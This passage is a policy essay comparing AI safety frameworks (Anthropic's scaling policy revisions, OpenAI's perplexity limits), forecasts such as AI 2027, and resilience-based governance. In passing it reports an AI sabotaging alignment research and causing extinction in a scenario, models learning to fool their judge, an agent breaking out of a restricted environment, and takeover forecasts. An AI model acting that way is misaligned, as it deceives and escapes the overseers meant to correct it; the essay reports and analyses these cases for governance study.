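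The rewrite also made the policy assume less about future tests and safeguards. Anthropic no longer tries to specify far in advance which tests will identify a dangerous model or which safeguards will be enough, so developers would have to argue for safety with whatever evidence they have at the time. The policy still starts from a list of dangers, but Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 added sabotage by AI systems to that list and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. These are large changes for two and a half years, and they suggest that the current list will also turn out to be incomplete.

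### Failures of prediction

Anthropic had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a threshold, but it found a "zone of ambiguity". Its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

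As a precaution, Anthropic turned on ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without proof that they were necessary. But a company that isn't sure its own model is dangerous will struggle to persuade governments to restrict everyone's models, so thresholds did little to help the part of the plan that depended on outsiders.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0, considers this a mistake in the original design. He had imagined a single threshold that models would cross early enough for companies to prevent serious harm, but late enough for the evidence to convince the public. He now expects a long period in which developers can't show whether the risk is low or high.

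The thresholds for AI research had the same problem. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but added that ruling out the ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

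In version 3.4, a model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If computing power and efficiency each grew threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. The doubling criterion is more precise than "dramatic acceleration", but applying it still requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

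The evaluation group METR tried to assess the acceleration at Anthropic with unusually good access. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. A more exact definition has therefore not yet produced a clear test.

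### Failures of incentive

The other problem, which better tests would not have solved, was that stopping would be expensive and competitors might not stop. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Governments acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and politicians became more interested in competitiveness and economic growth. One company may also be unable to provide some of the protection Anthropic once planned. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

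Karnofsky gives less weight to the political news. He says he had long thought sufficient regulation unlikely and had pushed for the rewrite since early 2025, mainly because of flaws in the policy's design. One flaw was that the policy discouraged honest assessments. If staff had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down, which would have hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, done the public little good. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he felt enormous pressure to find that models were below the thresholds.

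Here the two kinds of failure make each other worse. Suppose a model is exactly at a threshold, and each of five independent tests is equally likely to put it above or below. The chance that at least one test puts it below is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, so a company that wants to carry on can nearly always cite a result below the threshold. If the company had agreed in advance that any single result above the threshold would trigger its safeguards, the same tests would trigger them about 97% of the time. A rule for unclear evidence can therefore matter more than the exact position of the threshold. But acting on any single result above the threshold also produces more false alarms, and a company is unlikely to accept that rule if each alarm means a pause.

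The history of ASL-3 suggests that the difficulty of complying matters a great deal. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against misuse, and Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. Many teams had to cooperate, and an ambitious but achievable public goal gave them a reason to. He saw no comparable effort towards ASL-4, which people understood to require protection against state hackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky proposes setting goals that a company can reach, which makes compliance more likely but means that the goals depend on what is feasible as well as on what would be safe.

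### An honest retreat or a broken promise

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and became more positive as they studied it. They think that dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a Risk Report that admits to high risk while defending the release won't have the same effect. They were less worried than some other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The promise had also always had an exception, which covered extreme emergencies in version 1.0 and, in version 2.0, cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

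Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last, partly because no other leading company explains in such a structured way why it goes ahead with models used only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. Williams and Freund suggest extra commitments that would be a fairly small burden, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. They also point out that, if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should campaign harder for regulation.

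Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that admitting the change early was better than abandoning the policy on the day it applied. But he objects that people had trusted the promise, including some who relied on it when they took jobs at Anthropic or argued for voluntary commitments in place of law. In 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic benefited from this impression and should now call its plans intentions rather than commitments.

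The disagreement is partly about what makes a voluntary promise binding. Karnofsky regrets that people treated a first draft as sacred, and wants them to judge each revision on its merits. Mowshowitz answers that people's anger at a broken promise was what enforced it. He is right that a promise does little if there is no penalty for breaking it, but Karnofsky is also right that penalizing every revision would discourage companies from correcting mistakes. Neither position settles how outsiders can tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or just excuses a broken promise.

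Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, views the experiment more favourably. Companies tried precise if-then commitments voluntarily and found it extremely hard to specify sensible thresholds years in advance. The same thresholds might have been much harder to remove if governments had written them into law in 2023. This is a good argument for testing such policies before making them compulsory, but it doesn't help anyone who needed the original promise to hold in the meantime.

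### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued for a different kind of threshold in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

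Their suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text. Models process text in pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words. If a model gives probability *p*₁ to the first token that actually appears, *p*₂ to the second and so on for *N* tokens, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N ).

If every probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as though the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. It is also 8 if half the probabilities are 1/2 and half are 1/32, because the formula averages the logarithms. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

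In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains why he chose perplexity as a measure of progress. He argues that most of a model's abilities come from learning to predict huge amounts of text, so progress in prediction should track general progress. He expects important new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural. He writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," and that developers may not yet be testing for them.

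A limit on perplexity leaves the kind of danger much more open than Anthropic's list of weapons, sabotage and automated research does, so it could stop a model whose most dangerous ability nobody had named. But it relies on a closed assumption that perplexity tracks whatever makes models dangerous.

The speed of recent progress makes the proposal more urgent and harder to carry out. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A model series would take about 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the earlier rate but about seven weeks at the later one, which leaves little time to agree on a safeguard, build it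 and check it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores, called the measure an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that it misses much of what makes models capable. It covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that then teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. If two companies stopped pretraining at the same perplexity but one spent ten times as much as the other on reinforcement learning, their models might differ greatly in ability, yet both would be within the limit.

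Companies could also game such a limit by doing less pretraining and more reinforcement learning. That shift would be unfortunate because reinforcement learning is also how models learned to fool their judge in Google DeepMind's debate experiments. Goodhart's law applies here too, since perplexity may have tracked ability well while nobody had a reason to separate the two, and a limit would give every company a reason to do so.

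Even an honest comparison of perplexity is difficult. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/64. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity is 64. If the other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although both predict the word equally well. Measuring perplexity per character instead of per token would fix this, provided that everyone used the same text. The other objections are harder to answer, because the score in any units would still exclude what a model learns later.

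In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems about right. Pachocki also wrote about limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three more: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee them and how companies divide their computing power. Companies would find it harder to game several measures at once, but the measures will sometimes conflict, and someone will then have to decide which one to follow.

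OpenAI's proposal does not include a number for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. Constantin also reports that OpenAI says it suspended the training and testing of its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent had broken out of a restricted environment. If this is true, a leading company will sometimes stop without being forced to. But OpenAI stopped after a visible incident, and a threshold is supposed to trigger a pause before one happens.

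### Whether thresholds can change and still bind

Thresholds have to change, because nobody in 2023 could have written good ones for the models of 2026. But a threshold does little to constrain a developer that can loosen it alone just as it is about to apply. Two of Anthropic's revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy raise this concern. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that the company first had to meet it. Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold for AI research two weeks after Anthropic reported trouble ruling out that a model had reached it. There are reasonable explanations for both. Stopping every sophisticated insider may have been unrealistic, and Anthropic was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage, which was much of what the lower threshold required. But outsiders can't easily check such explanations when the same company writes,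 applies and revises the rule.

Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could announce and apply a weaker rule on the same day. A better procedure would let it tighten a rule immediately but loosen one only after, say, six months' notice and the agreement of someone who doesn't gain from the release. The lower AI research threshold would then have stayed in force until August 2026, and Anthropic would have had to make a full safety argument for any model that crossed it before then. This procedure doesn't require anyone to foresee what the next revision will be about.

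A company could also repeal the notice period, unless a law or an agreement with its competitors prevented it. California and New York now require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which makes revisions easier to see but lets the companies choose most of the content. Until someone outside the company has to approve a weaker rule, a developer will probably keep to its thresholds only while complying is less of a burden than the embarrassment of changing them. ASL-3 met that condition, but a long pause during a race probably would not.

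## Policy built on a forecast and policy built on resilience

Any outside approval of changes to an AI company's safety rules would probably come from a government. Governments also have to choose between preparing for the future they expect and preparing for futures nobody has described. Two works published in April 2025 lean in opposite directions. *AI 2027* describes one detailed scenario for the next few years. *AI as Normal Technology* advises governments to make society better at absorbing whatever shocks occur.

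### A scenario built on a feedback loop

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trends, wargames, experts' comments and the experience of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, at OpenAI. The story depends on a loop:

1. Companies use growing amounts of computing power to train better coding agents.
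2. The agents speed up AI research. By early 2026, AI software improves 1.5 times as fast as it would with human researchers alone.
3. Faster research produces better agents, which speed up research further.
4. In 2027 the agents take over all the coding, then the rest of the research, and about a year after they automate coding there is superintelligence.

The usual objection is that research also needs computing power, which AI can't quickly increase. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander, responds that about half of recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. If AI made that half ten times faster, overall progress would be five times faster even with no new chips. The same arithmetic implies modest gains early in the loop, since making software progress 1.5 times faster raises the overall rate by only 25% if hardware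 keeps growing as before.

In the story, China steals the leading American company's model, which makes the race closer. The company then finds signs that its AI is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

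AI 2027 is so detailed that the whole story is improbable, and its writers know this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the team chose a specific goal for the AI although they gave that goal a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Always choosing the most likely event would also have been unrealistic. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any single month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few such events.

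*AI 2027* takes its title from the year its authors considered most likely, but their median estimates were later. Someone can give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the forecast event will probably happen after 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile scenario for speed.

### From a prediction to a plan

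Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they tried to make *AI 2027* accurate and that it isn't a recommendation. Lifland describes three uses for it: people who disagree can say exactly where, people who agree can use it to decide what to work on, and a story reaches readers whom an abstract argument wouldn't.

Writing *AI 2027* influenced its authors' views on policy. They tried to write a slowdown ending that would still turn out well if alignment needed much more than two or three months, and they couldn't find one with believable politics. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) turns this into a general test, in which anyone proposing a policy tries to write a plausible scenario where it makes the world better. Many proposals fail. The exercise is an easy way to find missing steps, but a team that writes both the policy and the scenario will test the policy only against its own closed assumptions.

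In July 2026, the team published its recommendation in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence by ten years. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify that both comply. They spend the decade working on alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. The team still expects drastic change, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. In November 2026, AI Futures Project proposed that companies take a smaller first step by disclosing verified figures on how they divide their computing power.

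The plan leaves open what people will do with superintelligence, but it depends on a closed assumption about institutions. A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the plan requires political leaders to adopt the AI safety community's view of the race with China by 2028, and that it lacks a scenario in which the American government takes over the AI companies. MIRI also turned to seeking an international halt, but considered success very unlikely.

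### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products people build with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve quickly while most people's work hardly changes, because organisations have to redesign jobs, satisfy regulators and learn what the technology is good for. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged whole factories around them, which took about forty years.

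Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they distrust policies that depend on one. They particularly dislike nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because it gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and because a society that relies on a few models is more vulnerable to a failure in any one of them. They would rather put defences where the harm occurs. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email service can check the sender and the links. They also favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

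These measures leave the kind of danger fairly open, since an email filter or an incident database can help with a problem that nobody predicted. But resilience requires time to notice and repair harm, so the case for relying on these measures rests on the closed assumption that AI will spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did.

Suppose 1,000 organisations use an AI tool with a hidden fault that takes three years to find and fix. If the number of users doubles every two years, about 2,800 organisations will have the faulty tool by then, compared with about four million if it doubles every three months.

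Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge applies to these predictions too. Electricity spread slowly, but a new technology could break that pattern as easily as it could break the trends in *AI 2027*.

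### What the forecasts got right

*AI 2027* is easier to test because it makes many numerical predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would take about 32 months, and the rapid takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

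In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. That doesn't necessarily mean progress had sped up, because the update dropped some old predictions and changed how it counted others. The first grade also depended on the method, since averaging over individual predictions gave 75% rather than 65%, mainly because seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

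| | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Companies concentrate on AI that can code and speed up research | Largely correct |
| Pace | Superintelligence by about the end of 2027 | 65% of the predicted pace in the first grading, 70% to 90% in the second |
| Ability | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Revenue | $18 billion a year for the leading company by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
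| Competition | Rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leader | 0 to 2 months |
| Politics | China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Public opinion | AI becomes a much more important issue to voters | No rise in the survey the authors had chosen |

The authors call the last row their biggest error, although they suspect that they chose a poor survey. They also overestimated how good AI companies' security would be by mid-2026. In April 2026, the independent *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track. *AI 2027* was most accurate about what companies would try to build and how much customers would pay for it, and least accurate about how governments and the public would react. This is a problem for anyone using the scenario to plan policy, because its endings depend on a vote by officials and executives.

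Other forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under the direction of human researchers, describes an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects) predicted how well models would do on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The results were far better than either group had thought likely, in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions".

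The superforecasters were the furthest off. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of people who worked on machine learning had improved. A good record on other subjects therefore did not guarantee a good forecast about AI.

Forecasts of single abilities have also been too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half of it. The record therefore supports policy that depends on AI becoming faster and more useful, but not policy that depends on a particular score in a particular year.

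### METR's trend and the moving dates

*AI 2027* bases much of its forecast on METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. The doubling time is how long it takes for the length of tasks a model can reliably do to double, and small changes in it add up. A model that can reliably do one-hour tasks needs about 11 doublings to handle tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. That takes 77 months at the old rate of 7 months per doubling, 60 months at 5.5 and 44 months at 4.

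But nobody knows how long a task a model must manage before it can replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. By August the authors doubted that any finite length was the right one, so they added another method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If *U* is today's uplift, *V* the uplift at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI, and *d* the doubling time of *U* − 1, then

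months remaining = d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of U = 2, with V = 20 and d = 5, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4 in a survey, which would give 13 months. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its participants made the figure too low. An uplift of 1.2 would give 33 months. Disagreement about how useful AI is today therefore moves the forecast by 20 months, even if people agree about the future.

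The forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2027 in early 2024 to 2028 at publication and about 2030 by late 2025, then began to move earlier again. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would have AI researchers good enough to replace all its human ones. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected this in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

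The reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Since 2^0.8 is about 1.7, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80%, that range gives an AI contribution between 1.2 and 2.4, so "five months ahead" is very uncertain.

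Other people changed their minds in the same weeks. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. According to the headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), experts expect superintelligence perhaps as soon as next year. According to Mowshowitz, many of these people were responding to METR's report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their conclusions separately.

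### How slow diffusion has held up

Narayanan and Kapoor made fewer predictions that can be checked, and twenty months is too short to disprove a claim about decades. The evidence on adoption is mixed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report* that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using it every week. More than half the population used it in some countries, but probably under 10% did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to comparisons with the personal computer, because a computer used to cost thousands of dollars and because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week is counted as an adopter.

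Economic statistics fit their view better. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that AI tools made some workers more productive but that the effect wasn't yet visible in statistics for the whole economy. The effect probably would have been visible if AI had already transformed most jobs. But customers were paying OpenAI about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, which they are unlikely to have done for something they rarely used.

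The assumption that AI spreads slowly is much weaker for AI companies themselves. A company can give its researchers a new model on the day it finishes training, because it needs no regulator's approval and its staff already know how to use the model. If METR is roughly right about Anthropic, AI has already changed the pace of work in the industry that matters most to the feedback loop. Even if hospitals and law firms took thirty years to reorganise, that would not delay a danger that arose inside a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore supports relying on resilience against fraud, faulty products and job losses more than against a misaligned AI doing research.

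### Planning towards one end state

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, objects to a habit that both forecasters and alignment researchers can fall into. She uses the distinction between dynamists and stasists from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Dynamists want a world of constant experiment and competition, in which nobody decides the result beforehand. Stasists want stability and control, with detailed rules that apply to everyone.

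Toner thinks that AI safety as a whole isn't stasist but that some of its favourite policies are. These include keeping the number of leading AI projects small, restricting access to dangerous technology and, for a time in 2023, requiring a licence to train the most capable models. She also criticises people in the field for asking one another what their "theory of victory" is. Working backwards from a goal is a reasonable way to plan, but it can fix people's attention on one outcome. Nearly every theory of victory Toner has heard involves a single project building AGI, and people usually put off thinking about what happens after that project wins.

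Toner accepts the objection that an open future is no use to people who are dead or powerless. Misaligned AI could end such a future, and so could a small group that used AI to seize power. A busy economy run by AI systems wouldn't count as dynamism, because people would no longer be taking part. She wants society to prevent these outcomes without concentrating so much power that it loses the open future anyway.

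Toner admits she doesn't have a solution. She favours policies including transparency, independent audits and, with some caution at the frontier, openly available models. These leave room for correction, but they would do little to stop a company that had decided to race. She is more convincing about what to avoid than about how to deal with a danger that needs one firm decision.

### Keeping options open

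William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, also declines to choose an end state. In *Better Futures* (2025), he argues that people should assume they have almost no idea what the best possible future looks like. He proposes aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and society can still go in many directions. These conditions are specific enough to rule out a dictatorship that made everyone comfortable.

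Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests preventing AI-assisted coups, delaying claims to resources in space, slowing the intelligence explosion and making new institutions temporary. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a good example of a institution that began on temporary terms. Its founders signed only interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States. Talks on permanent agreements began five years later, and the agreements took effect four years after that.

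MacAskill suggests that a law could also expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. Suppose a law lapses once the world has used twenty times this year's computing power, and use grows fourfold a year. The world would use 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 times this year's amount in the first three years, so the law would lapse just before the end of the third. If use stayed flat, the law would last twenty years. Legislators would have to reconsider the law sooner when the technology was changing faster, without anyone having to forecast the pace.

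Keeping options open also involves predictions. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* points out that nobody knows much about a world after AGI, so a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one later. An expiry date answers part of this objection, but if a limit on dangerous AI training lapses unless every signatory renews it, a single government can end it by failing to renew.

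Some dangers also need early, binding action, and a flexible policy toward them can eliminate future options. Nobody can reverse a successful AI takeover, and a country that waits for clear proof of the danger may get it only when the takeover happens. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed. MacAskill's proposals already include some early, binding action, since slowing an intelligence explosion would require governments to bind companies and each other beforehand.

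Legislators can sensibly make a rule binding when the harm it is meant to prevent would be permanent, and temporary when the main uncertainty is about what people should want. A ban on letting AI systems train their successors without supervision would then be binding, while a decision about the legal rights of AI systems would be temporary. A binding rule can stay in force until legislators vote to end it, rather than needing a vote to keep it.

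### Choosing across many scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios deserve a plan. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. The UK government takes a similar approach in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which gives officials five scenarios for testing their policies.

Sarma and colleagues divide policies into two kinds. Robust ones are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technology. They include technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Others, such as strict near-term safety requirements or waiting to see what happens to jobs, make sense only on a particular timeline. Governments can still adopt these, but they should state what they are assuming and which evidence would change their minds,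 such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks by themselves.

This method is only as good as its list of scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to lengthen that list. It sorts catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, which moves events from the third group into the second, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much it would cost. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

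In the simplest version of the model, losses over a period *t* are the sum of the losses *Z* from each event, and events arrive at an average rate λ, so

expected loss = λ × t × E[Z].

Suppose the only AI accidents an insurer has seen occur once every ten years and cost £10 million each, for an expected loss of £1 million a year. Its scenario team then describes an attack that would cost £5 billion, and the underwriters think it might happen once in 500 years. That adds £10 million a year to the expected loss, ten times the amount from past accidents. If the true rate is once in 5,000 years, the attack adds only £1 million a year.

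Underwriters can easily be wrong by a factor of ten about something that has never happened, so this process turns some unawareness into Knightian uncertainty, but not into risk. That is still an improvement because people can argue about an estimate for a described event. Keeping the teams separate also matters because people who have spent a month on a vivid story are likely to overestimate its probability. A story that depends on five independent details, each 80% likely, has only a 33% chance of being true.

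Once planners have a list of scenarios, they can look for a policy that does acceptably in all of them instead of the best policy for one. The invented scores below range from 0 (a catastrophe) through 5 (acceptable) to 10 (the best anyone could achieve in that scenario).

| Policy | AI automates AI research in 2027 | AI spreads slowly over decades | Dangerous models become freely available |
|---|---|---|---|
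| Strict limits on training now | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Wait for visible harm | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Resilience only | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Resilience, plus a legal power to halt training | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Only the last policy is acceptable in all three scenarios, although it isn't the best choice in either of the first two. Planners need only a rough idea of the probabilities to choose it. If we leave out the third scenario and call the probability of the first one *p*, the last policy beats strict limits when *p* is below about 67% and beats resilience alone when *p* is above 25%. Someone who puts *p* at 30% and someone who puts it at 60% should therefore both support this policy, even though they disagree considerably about the future.

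The result depends on the 5 in the first column, which assumes that a government would use its power to halt training in time. If it hesitated, that score would fall to 2, and the policy would be no better than resilience alone where it mattered most. Sarma and colleagues warn against automatic "trip wires", because people struggle to specify capability thresholds in advance and the right response depends on circumstances. But they also observe that AI has passed many remarkable milestones and none has changed policy much, which suggests that leaving everything to judgement also has drawbacks. Officials could choose a warning sign beforehand that would trigger an automatic 60-day pause, and decide what happens next once the pause begins.

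Planners can't compare policies against a scenario they haven't listed, so they have to ask which policies would leave people able to respond to one. The power to halt training would help against many dangers nobody has described, provided they come from new models. Independent inspectors would help if they could investigate anything unusual, but much less if the law let them check only for known weapons.

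Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their robust policies may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. A policy that takes three years to set up isn't robust to 2027, even if it works in 2030 or 2050. Governments that take the November forecasts seriously should therefore start with whatever they can finish soonest. A legislature that began in December 2026 and took six months could have a power to halt training in force by June 2027, while an inspectorate that took three years to staff would not be ready until the end of 2029.
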